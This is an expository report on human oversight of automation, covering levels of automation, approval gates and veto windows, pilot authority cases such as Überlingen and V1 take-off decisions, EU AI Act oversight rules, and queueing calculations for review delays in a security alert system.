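### Experiments on which stage to automate

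In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a simulated control task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. They assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both in various combinations. Thirty people worked through trials in which the automation sometimes failed.

Having the computer implement the chosen option helped people most while the automation worked, but made recovery worse when the automation failed. Having the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, they performed worse than either did alone, so sharing a function is not automatically a safe compromise. The result on implementation may matter less for an alert system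 than it did in the experiment, because an analyst can add a firewall rule in seconds.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two later experiments that compared automated analysis with automated advice on what to do. In the earlier one (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for largely opposite responses, so mistaking one for the other is dangerous. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

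Both displays improved the pilots' responses when accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate display did worse than those with no aid, mostly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Inaccurate information did more harm on the command display than on the status display. Each group had only nine pilots, but they were professionals doing a version of their own job, which is rare in this research.

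Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people decide which targets to engage in a military simulation. One kind of aid organised the information, and three others gave increasing amounts of help with the decision. The researchers set the aids' reliability at 80% or 60%. Accurate aids led to faster decisions. At 80% reliability, an aid's errors reduced accuracy more with the three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid.

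These results favour showing an analyst the evidence without a recommended block, but applying them to the alert system is a large extrapolation. The aids in Rovira's experiment were right in most cases, whereas only 3.5% of the system's alerts are real. An analyst who rejects hundreds of proposed blocks a day has little reason to assume that the next one is right. The danger may instead be that the analyst rejects a real alert out of habit.

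Manzey and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When valves stuck or leaked, or sensors failed, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. One group worked without an aid, a second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had an aid that also listed the steps to take. In the fourth group, the aid carried out all the steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis and plan, so the confirmation served as an approval gate.

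All three aids improved performance and reduced workload, to a degree that depended on how much they automated. Only the students with the approval gate had trouble returning to manual work when the aid failed. Students relied uncritically on all three aids to a similar extent, although Manzey and colleagues had expected them to check the more automated aids less carefully. Withholding the recommendation therefore did not protect these students against a wrong diagnosis, whereas it had partly protected Sarter and Schroeder's pilots.

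In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues found a different pattern with an earlier version of the same simulation. They compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. Operators with the veto did better after the automation failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. This is encouraging for veto windows, but Manzey and colleagues point out that the result is hard to interpret because the veto's fixed time limit put the groups under different time pressure, and practice also had strong effects.

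### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Experiments like these use different combinations of stages and levels, so comparing them requires a common measure. In 2010, Wickens and colleagues proposed the degree of automation. As Manzey and colleagues explain, the degree rises when a system reaches a higher level within a stage or also automates a later stage. An alert that reads "suspicious login" has a low degree of automation, one that reads "password guessing from a shared address" has a higher degree, and one that also recommends a block has a higher degree still.

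Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey used this measure in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation. They then ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no relation.

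Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, with equal performance at the lower two and significantly worse performance at the highest. Performance is worse at the higher degree in two of the three pairs of conditions and tied in the third, so the version of tau that corrects for ties gives −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. Tau would be the same whether accuracy at the highest degree fell from 95% to 90% or to 40%, as long as the difference was significant. The method can therefore combine very different experiments, but it measures only how consistent an effect is, not how large.

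Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and, less consistently, workload fell. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness. These harms were most likely to appear when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. They concluded that the benefits and harms trade off directly, so a designer can choose an allocation to suit routine work or failures but not both.

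If this is right, an approval gate, a veto window and an after-action review all lie beyond the point where the problems become likely, because software selects the action in all three. Moving a checkpoint from review back to approval would let the reviewer stop a wrong block, but it would not necessarily restore the reviewer's understanding of what is happening on the network. To move back before that point, the designer would have to remove the software's recommendation and let the reviewer choose a response from the analysed evidence.

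The evidence for this boundary is mixed. Endsley and Kaber found that situation awareness rose when the computer selected the option, contrary to the pattern in the meta-analysis. The experiments also mix two kinds of failure. Sarter and Schroeder studied wrong advice from an aid that was still running, while much of the other evidence concerns people who have to work manually after losing an aid. Analysts in the alert system see wrong proposals about 500 times a day but might lose the detector only once a year, and if it did fail, there would be too many events to handle manually.

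### Does the trade-off occur in real work?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may predict results in simple tasks. They reject its use for complex work because only four of its 18 experiments included participants who were not students. They present the results of those four and add their own experiment, in which licensed operators used a full-scale nuclear plant simulator with four levels of procedure automation.

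| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after automation failed | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their expertise | −0.82 | no result | no result | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 | no result | no result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial pilots (Sarter and Schroeder) | 1 | no result | no result | no result |
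| Licensed nuclear plant operators | 0 | no result | 0 | 1 |

The figures are Kendall's tau correlations with degree of automation. Only the pilots showed the expected improvement in routine work. In the plant simulator, more automation made no clear difference to routine performance or workload, and the operators' situation awareness rose substantially, although the model predicted it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the model in complex work, and they criticise Onnasch and colleagues for not warning about applying it there.

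This is a strong argument against relying on the predicted benefits, but a weaker one against the predicted harm to performance after a failure. The table has only one result for performance after a failure, from the study of air traffic controllers. A zero means only that the researchers found no significant difference, which is more likely in small experiments, and professionals are hard to recruit in large numbers. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did worse with wrong advice than with none, but the table records only their routine performance.

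Jamieson and Skraaning also report that practitioners have tried using levels of automation and given them up. According to an FAA working group, several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of flight-deck automation as a simple hierarchy. With experience, they concluded that there was no such hierarchy, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in many combinations. The airlines then revised their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had discussed the levels over five or six meetings asked the audience whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

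The dispute began with a paper by Kaber, who had helped develop the levels with Endsley. In Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he admits that individual experiments conflict and that the models do not reliably describe how operators behave. He wants researchers to repair the models with finer distinctions and more realistic studies. Until something better exists, he thinks designers should keep using the models because they are handy and the best the field can offer. He also cites the six levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering standards body, as a sign that the idea is useful.

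Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, especially for designing dangerous systems, and that researchers can reject it before they have a replacement. They doubt that finer levels would help, because these would need even more data on human performance, and 65 years of research have not produced enough for the coarse levels. They also note that the SAE scale of driving automation leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both systems intervene in steering or speed.

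Endsley defended the levels in the same journal in 2018, in a paper whose title calls level of automation "a key aspect of autonomy design". That position can survive most of the criticism, because the levels can describe a design choice without predicting its effects. Somebody still has to specify whether the alert software waits for approval, and "level 5" is a short way to do it. The evidence doesn't support telling a client that level 5 will give its analysts better situation awareness than level 7. A team could test the effect of a recommendation by showing a recommended block to half its analysts and only the supporting facts to the other half. With some 250 false alarms a day in each group, it would soon learn whether the recommendation makes analysts pass more of them.

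### What a single scale leaves out

You can identify a system's level of automation accurately and still know little about how the person and the machine work together. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represents them all. They also had to decide whether one operator should communicate with the automation privately or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation.

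In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) centre their criticism on this omission. They want robots to work as interdependent teammates, and they argue that designers should ask what each party needs from the other as well as who performs a function. Their method, interdependence analysis, breaks a task into the capacities it requires. For each capacity, the designer records whether a party can provide it alone, can provide it unreliably, needs help or cannot provide it, and whether the other party could help. These ratings lead to requirements for what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and for how it can direct the other's actions.

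For the assessment of a password-guessing alert, part of such an analysis might look like this.

| Capacity needed | Software | Analyst | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failed logins from every address | Can do it alone | Cannot do it at this volume | A display of the count and of the rule that it matched |
| Recognising a shared gateway | Can do it, but not reliably | Can correct mistakes | A way to mark an address as shared, for this alert and later ones |
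| Knowing that an exam is under way | Cannot do it | Can do it alone | A way to postpone blocks for a set period |
| Knowing how long a block will last | Can do it alone | Needs the software to report it | An expiry time next to each proposed block |

An approval gate is at level 5 whether it provides all four of these or none. With none, the analyst sees an address and two buttons and has little basis for the decision. The method helps a designer notice such gaps, and unlike rating people and machines separately, it treats the analyst's knowledge as something the software can use. But it relies on the designer's judgement for every entry, and it does not predict how accurate the analyst will be. It makes fewer predictions, which is the main reason it avoids the weakness that Jamieson and Skraaning attack.

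In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Shneiderman criticises the scale for having only one dimension, so that more automation always means less human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and recommends that designers usually aim for a high level of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user previews the picture, can change the settings and chooses when to take it.

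Shneiderman's scheme also has a place for other combinations of human control and automation. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, and the skill is the point. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control because it has to inflate before a person could react. He also warns about the extremes, where people cannot intervene in the automation or can make dangerous mistakes that the machine could have prevented.

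His example of devices for giving morphine to patients shows how a design can rise on both axes. A simple drip delivers a steady dose and is low on both. A more automated device can vary the dose without giving the patient any control, while another lets the patient press a button for more. The design he prefers lets the patient request a dose, limits how much the device can deliver, and sends information to hospital staff who can step in. The limit slightly restricts the patient's control but prevents an overdose.

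In the alert system, two designs at level 7 can differ in the same way. One blocks an address indefinitely and sends the analyst a notice containing only the address. The other blocks it for 15 minutes, shows which users the block affects, and lets the analyst lift the block, extend it, or exempt the address from future blocks. Both designs act immediately and automatically, but the second gives the analyst much more control over the result.

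The two axes are not fully independent, however. If an attacker needs only ten seconds to do serious damage and an analyst needs five minutes to assess an alert, no display can let the analyst decide in time whether the software should act. The analyst can still control what happens next and help write the rule for future cases. Shneiderman's scheme would count both as human control, but someone the software has wrongly locked out of an exam may care only that nobody had control over the block when it took effect.

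## Human-centred design and who has final authority

Designers who want people to keep control of a machine often call their approach human-centred, but the term has two meanings. Human-centred design is a process in which designers study the people who will use a system and test designs with them. Human-centred automation is a set of principles, developed for aviation, about how a person and a machine should work together. Its main principle gives the person final authority, which is the right to decide when the two disagree. The design process doesn't include this rule. For example, a team designing an airbag could study car crashes and test its ideas with drivers, but it would still let the airbag deploy without the driver's approval.

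### A process and a set of principles

ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, describes four activities. Designers study who the users are, what they do and where they work. They then state what the users require, produce a design, and evaluate it with users against those requirements. If the evaluation reveals a problem, they return to whichever activity needs correcting.

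For the alert system, designers might begin by watching analysts work through a morning's alerts. They would probably find that the help desk uses the system too, because students call there when a block locks them out. They might require that an analyst be able to tell within 30 seconds whether many people share an address. To test this, they would give analysts a prototype and a set of old alerts, time them, and change the screen if the analysts took too long.

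The idea of human-centred automation comes from Charles Billings, who worked on aircraft automation at NASA. His *Human-centered aircraft automation* (Billings, 1991) proposed guidelines for making automation as useful as possible to pilots "without compromising human authority". His principles start from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. The pilot must therefore be in command, which requires being involved in the flight and informed about it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. Because pilots make mistakes, the automation should also monitor them. The pilot must know what the automation is about to do, and the automation needs information about what the pilot intends.

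The argument that operators should be in command because they are responsible is partly about fairness. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings arguing that air traffic controllers need full authority because others will ultimately hold them responsible. But this only shows that responsibility and authority should go together. An organisation could also achieve that by giving a decision to the machine and no longer blaming the operator for the result.

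Designers can also separate the two, as in the most automated cockpit the NASA team modelled. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett, a member of that team, warns that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits and call for help, so the person has to notice every problem unaided.

Some writers combine the process and the principles. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) uses "human-centred automation" to mean something close to the ISO process. It recommends that designers involve controllers in development, test new tools in simulations with people, introduce the tools gradually and watch closely for problems. However, the process and the principles lead to different demands for a human checkpoint.

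| At the checkpoint | Human-centred design | Human-centred automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | Whatever users turn out to need when they do the task | What the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next |
| Time allowed | Whatever the stated requirements call for, tested with users | Enough for the person to decide before the machine does |
| Power to stop or reverse | Depends on the requirements | The person can always overrule the machine |

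A checkpoint can meet the requirements analysts state without leaving them in command. Suppose analysts try a two-minute veto window and like it because alerts no longer pile up. The design may meet every requirement they stated. But if an analyst needs five minutes to assess an alert, the block takes effect before they can decide whether to veto it.

The opposite failure, authority without information, contributed to a crash near Strasbourg in 1992. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes how the pilots of an Airbus A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. But the autopilot was in a mode where their entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended much faster than they intended. They could have overruled the autopilot at any time, but they did not notice the difference until the last second.

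Manufacturers also disagree about how much authority pilots should have. The A320's software keeps the aircraft within set flight limits, and according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), pilots can override it only by switching off certain flight control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, the crew can push past the limits. Billings's rule favours letting the crew do this. Fixed limits are safer if pilots would exceed them by mistake more often than they would need to in an emergency.

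### Exceptions to the rule

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, accepts human authority as a reasonable principle but doubts that it should always hold. He places the boundary of that authority between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. In his reading, an approval gate (level 5) preserves the person's final authority, while a veto window (level 6) violates it because the machine can act without anyone's agreement.

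One of his examples is a system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. When the computer predicts a collision, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up aggressively, the computer does nothing more, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and pulls up itself. This is a good case for machine authority because a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot use final authority.

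The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, suggests a milder exception. After a ground warning, the pilots applied maximum thrust to climb but forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that a device that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. Such a device would cancel the pilots' earlier command only to carry out a later one that plainly contradicted it, so it would take less authority from them than a machine that decides whether to climb.

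The best arrangement can also depend on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki describes a computer simulation in which he and two colleagues compared an approval gate (level 5), a veto window (level 6) and letting the machine act and then inform the operator (level 7) for closing off a leak in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the task, and level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. Level 5 was not the best on either measure. The operators were simulated, so the result depends on the assumed reliability of both people and machines.

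### An engine failure near take-off decision speed

Inagaki's most detailed argument concerns an aircraft accelerating along a runway. Until it reaches a speed called V1, the pilots can start braking and expect to stop on the runway. The standard rule is to stop if an engine fails below V1, and to take off and then make an emergency landing if it fails at or above V1. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions.

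The rule is simple, but pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. A pilot may therefore accept the alert, reject it, or hesitate.

Inagaki compared the expected loss from leaving the decision to the pilot with the expected loss from giving it to a computer. Each is a sum over all the possible outcomes. Some invented numbers show how such a comparison works:

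- Of all engine-failure alerts, 20% are false.
- The computer always stops the aircraft when an alert sounds below V1. The pilot recognises half of the false alerts and never dismisses a real one.
- A needless stop costs 1 unit far below V1 and 5 units just below it, where the aircraft is faster and has less runway left.
- The pilot hesitates on 5% of alerts and then stops. Far below V1 this delay costs nothing, but just below V1 it means that braking starts too late and the aircraft runs off the runway, which costs 100 units.

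| Speed when the alert sounds | Expected loss if the computer decides | Expected loss if the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 20% × 1 = 0.2 | 10% × 1 = 0.1 |
| Just below V1 | 20% × 5 = 1 | 95% × 10% × 5 + 5% × 100 ≈ 5.5 |

Far below V1, the pilot does better because they can recognise false alerts and avoid needless stops. Just below V1, the computer does better because it never hesitates, even though it makes twice as many needless stops. If the pilot never hesitated either, their expected loss there would be only 0.5. With these numbers, the computer is safer if the pilot hesitates on more than about one alert in 200.

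Inagaki concluded from his model that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these points, the choice depends on the situation. His mathematical proof about the model shows that the rule of human authority can fail, but an airline would need real hesitation and false-alarm rates to know at what speed it fails.

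Better displays can also help pilots decide without taking the decision from them. The usual display reads "Engine failure", which a pilot has to translate into "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But Inagaki reports that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between the pilot and the computer did. A pilot who obeys a one-word instruction within a second also has little chance to judge whether it is right, so the machine makes much of the decision even though the pilot has formal authority.

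Aircraft designers sometimes go further and withhold information. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since V1. This conflicts with the principle of keeping the pilot informed, but it avoids prompting the pilot to stop when it is too late.

The airline industry seems to have reduced runway overruns after rejected take-offs while leaving the decision with the pilot. Gallagher (2026), an insurance broker, reports that these overruns are now rare and credits training that made pilots more inclined to continue, along with automated spoilers and braking that stop the aircraft more reliably once pilots decide to abort. Gallagher does not separate the effects of these changes. The changes do suggest that, instead of giving the machine authority over the decision, the industry can settle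 as much of it as possible before the aircraft moves and automate what follows.

The alert system has a similar point of no return, when the attacker finds the right password and starts copying files. Unlike a pilot, who can read the aircraft's speed, the analyst usually doesn't know how close the attacker is to that point. A rule that shifts authority to the software when time is short would therefore need a substitute for V1, such as the first successful login after many failures.

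### Collision advisories and the Überlingen accident

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a traffic alert and collision avoidance system. TCAS calculates the position of nearby aircraft from their radio replies and, if one is a threat, issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

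According to Inagaki, a TCAS advisory appears 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. TCAS automatically gathers and analyses information and recommends a manoeuvre, but the pilot carries it out.

At Überlingen, an air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The crew kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the advisory, repeated his instruction. The crew of the cargo aircraft were also descending, following an advisory from their own TCAS.

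The Russian crew had to choose between a machine and another person, and international rules did not make clear which to obey, so this was not the simple case of people wrongly overruling a machine that it is sometimes taken to be. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, clarified the rules in 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

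The pilot still flies the aircraft and can refuse an advisory in an emergency, so the machine does not have complete authority. But the rule greatly restricts the pilot's discretion, and the need for coordination between aircraft is a strong reason for that restriction. An advisory to climb is safe partly because the other aircraft is told to descend. A pilot who descends instead also defeats the other crew's correct response. Giving each person final authority can therefore fail when safety depends on several people making compatible choices.

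### Automation that changes who does what

According to the take-off analysis, authority should shift between person and machine during operation. Researchers call automation adaptive if the machine makes the change and adaptable if the person does. An ordinary autopilot is adaptable because pilots often hand navigation over to it during cruise and take some of it back for the landing.

Adaptive automation needs a trigger. Inagaki describes three kinds:

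- A critical event, such as an incoming missile. This is the easiest to implement, but the same event may overload one operator and not another.
- A measurement of the person, such as performance or heart rate. This suits individuals better, but operators may dislike the monitoring, and the measurement may reveal a problem only after help was needed.
- A model that predicts when the person will need help. This can act earlier, but only if the model is accurate.

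The software in the alert system might switch from an approval gate to a veto window in response to a sudden burst of alerts from one server, an analyst taking twice as long as usual, or a forecast of overload during an exam. If the system were adaptable, the senior analyst on duty would make that switch instead.

The main argument for letting the machine decide when to switch control, which Rouse made in 1988, is that people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting and supervising it. Some experiments that Inagaki reviews support this. Tired participants were less likely to turn on automation when they should have, and automatic switching worked better when workload changed abruptly. Other experiments favoured leaving the choice to people. In one, participants managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to use the automation. The evidence therefore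 does not justify using one method for every task.

*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) tested whether adaptive automation works better at some stages of information processing than at others. Forty students cleared simulated aircraft to land while watching a gauge. One group worked manually. For each of the other four groups, the computer could help with a different stage. The help switched on when a student's performance on the gauge fell one standard deviation below their average in practice, and off when it rose one standard deviation above that average.

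Students cleared the largest share of aircraft when the automation helped carry out actions, although the overall difference between stages was only marginally significant. In the second trial, that group also did significantly better than the manual group while the automation was off. While the automation was on, gauge performance was significantly better when it helped students gather information or carry out actions than when it helped them analyse information.

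Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to changing automation of simple sensory and physical functions than of analysis and decisions. This is plausible, but each group had only eight students. The simulation also presented five aircraft at a time to groups that had help gathering information or carrying out actions, and six to groups that had help with analysis or decisions. The researchers chose these numbers to make the workload similar, but the difference makes it harder to attribute the results to the type of function alone.

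The experiment also exposed a fault in the trigger. The analysis aid was a table of information about every aircraft, and students did worse on the gauge while the table was displayed. The trigger was based on the assumption that the aid would reduce workload, so once the aid switched on, it was unlikely to switch off. The same could happen in the alert system if software responded to a slow analyst by displaying a long summary of every case.

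IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, used bad decisions to trigger automation. Eighteen students and staff guided simulated aircraft, and the software counted a decision as bad if it increased the number of predicted conflicts between aircraft. After one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the setting, the software proposed course changes for the next 30 seconds. It carried out each proposal after 15 seconds unless the participant vetoed it.

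The strictest setting led to significantly fewer conflicts than manual control, and the median number of urgent conflict alerts fell from two to zero. Overall workload did not fall significantly, because participants became more frustrated. Some had planned two or three moves ahead, and the software's proposals disrupted plans it had no information about. Billings's principle that each side needs to know the other's intent applies here.

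The more dangerous problem is not knowing who is in charge. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya accidentally switched on the mode that makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. He decided to land anyway but did not cancel the mode correctly. Inagaki explains that the pilot pushed the aircraft down while the autopilot made increasingly strong inputs to climb, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. The pilot had switched on this mode himself, but adaptive automation also makes changes that nobody requested.

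Suppose an analyst in the alert system leaves a doubtful case open while phoning the help desk, believing that the software will wait for approval. If a burst of alerts has just switched the system to a veto window, the software will block the address during the call. The screen should show which rule applies to each case and when the software will act. Changing the rule only for new alerts would also prevent this mistake. The trigger for changing the rule should not react to every small fluctuation, because switching too often disrupted performance in experiments that alternated between manual and automatic control at intervals of 15 to 60 seconds.

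### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes rules on human oversight for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

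- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because it did not flag it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Assigning oversight to an employee who is untrained or is not allowed to overrule the system would therefore not meet this requirement.

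These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as air defence. The password example would probably fall outside the high-risk rules too, because the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity from one of the main high-risk categories.

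For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not determine where the checkpoint belongs. A person can disregard a recommendation at an approval gate, override a proposed action during a veto window or reverse an action afterwards. The Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many cases one person may have to review. Its general requirement for effective oversight does exclude some designs, such as relying on a right to reverse an action that nobody can undo.

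Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Even this rule leaves important choices to the deployer. It does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first reviewer's answer, which could affect how much the second review adds. It also sets no time limit for the two confirmations, although the person being sought may leave the area while the reviewers are still comparing photographs.

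## How a checkpoint adds delay

A human checkpoint takes longer than the decision itself, because the case has to reach a person and the decision has to reach whoever or whatever carries it out. At an approval gate, the delay has six parts: the time it takes to notice the alert, wait for a free reviewer, gather context, decide, pass the decision to someone with permission to act, and put the action into effect.

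In the alert system, the reviewer's 5 minutes cover gathering context and deciding. The split in the table, 4 minutes for context and 1 for deciding, is an assumption, and the times for noticing, passing on and acting are invented. The waiting times come from a calculation explained below.

| Part of the delay | Two reviewers on duty | Three reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 minute | 1 minute |
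| Waiting in the queue | 21 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Gathering context | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Deciding | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Passing the decision on | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Acting | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 30 minutes | 10.5 minutes |

Operators can take a long time to notice that something needs their attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied how many drones one operator can manage. They divided a drone's waiting time into the operator's reorientation and interaction, queues when several drones need attention, and waits caused by a loss of situation awareness, when the operator doesn't notice that a drone needs attention. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, an MIT report for Boeing, found that loss of situation awareness accounted for most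 of the waiting. A team that times its analysts only from when they open an alert will miss this delay.

### The time margin

Whether 30 minutes is too long depends on when the harm becomes irreversible. The time margin is the time left over after the response:

time margin = time from the start of the event to irreversible harm − time until the alert − delay from alert to completed action

The delay before a response includes the time until the alert, which is easy to forget. The password detector counts failed logins over ten minutes, so an attacker may have been guessing for nearly that long before anyone could respond.

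Suppose an attacker will do irreversible damage 40 minutes after the alert. The average response beats that deadline by 10 minutes with two reviewers and 29.5 minutes with three, but some responses are still late. Delays outside the queue total 9 minutes, so the response is late whenever an alert queues for more than 31 minutes. This happens to about 25% of alerts with two reviewers, including four or five real attacks a day, and to about one alert in 5,000 with three.

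Nuclear safety analysts make a similar calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that starts with the time between a reactor's shutdown and an undesired end state, and takes account of the delay before the operators' cue, their median response time and the time they need to work the controls. Half of all crews are slower than the median, so a small positive margin is not reassuring. The method therefore estimates the probability that a crew fails to respond in time:

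P = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ)

T is the time available for the response, m is the median response time, σ measures how much the logarithm of response time varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.7, a crew with twice the median time available fails about 16% of the time, and a crew with four times the median fails about 2% of the time.

### The queue

Queueing theory treats alerts as customers and reviewers as servers. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same idea to teams in which both people and software serve the queue. The standard formula for several servers comes from the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who published it in 1917 for telephone exchanges. It uses these symbols:

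- λ is the average number of alerts that arrive per hour, here 518/24, or about 21.6;
- μ is the number of alerts one reviewer can handle per hour, here 12;
- c is the number of reviewers on duty;
- a = λ/μ is the average amount of work arriving, measured in reviewers, here 1.8;
- ρ = a/c is the utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that arriving cases take up.

The probability that an alert has to wait is:

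P(wait) = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = a^c / (c!(1 − ρ))

The average wait, counting alerts that don't wait at all, is:

W = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

With two reviewers, ρ is 0.9 and B is 1.8²/(2 × 0.1), or 16.2. P(wait) is therefore 16.2/(1 + 1.8 + 16.2), or about 0.85. The reviewers can handle 24 alerts an hour and 21.6 arrive, so the average wait is 0.85/2.4 hours, or about 21 minutes.

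| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait | Wait exceeded by 5% of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180% | All, eventually | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 90% | 85% | 21 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 35% | 1.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 45% | 13% | 18 seconds | 2 minutes |

Two reviewers can be too few even though they are idle 10% of the time, because alerts arrive irregularly and reviewers cannot save idle time for the next cluster. Adding a third reviewer raises capacity by half and cuts the average wait by more than 90%. Adding a fourth shortens it by little more than a minute.

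The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly around 5 minutes, and that reviewers take alerts in order of arrival. It also assumes the same number of reviewers at every hour. Keeping two reviewers on duty around the clock takes six eight-hour shifts a day, and keeping three takes nine.

### Bursts, night shifts and related alerts

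Alerts rarely arrive at a steady rate. If the university's system produces 30 alerts an hour for half the day and 13.2 an hour for the other half, the daily total is unchanged. But two reviewers can handle only 24 an hour, so they fall behind by 6 an hour during the busy half and end it with a backlog of about 72. Clearing that backlog takes nearly seven hours of the quiet half. With three reviewers, the average wait during the busy half is about 7 minutes, up from 1.5 minutes when alerts arrive at a steady rate.

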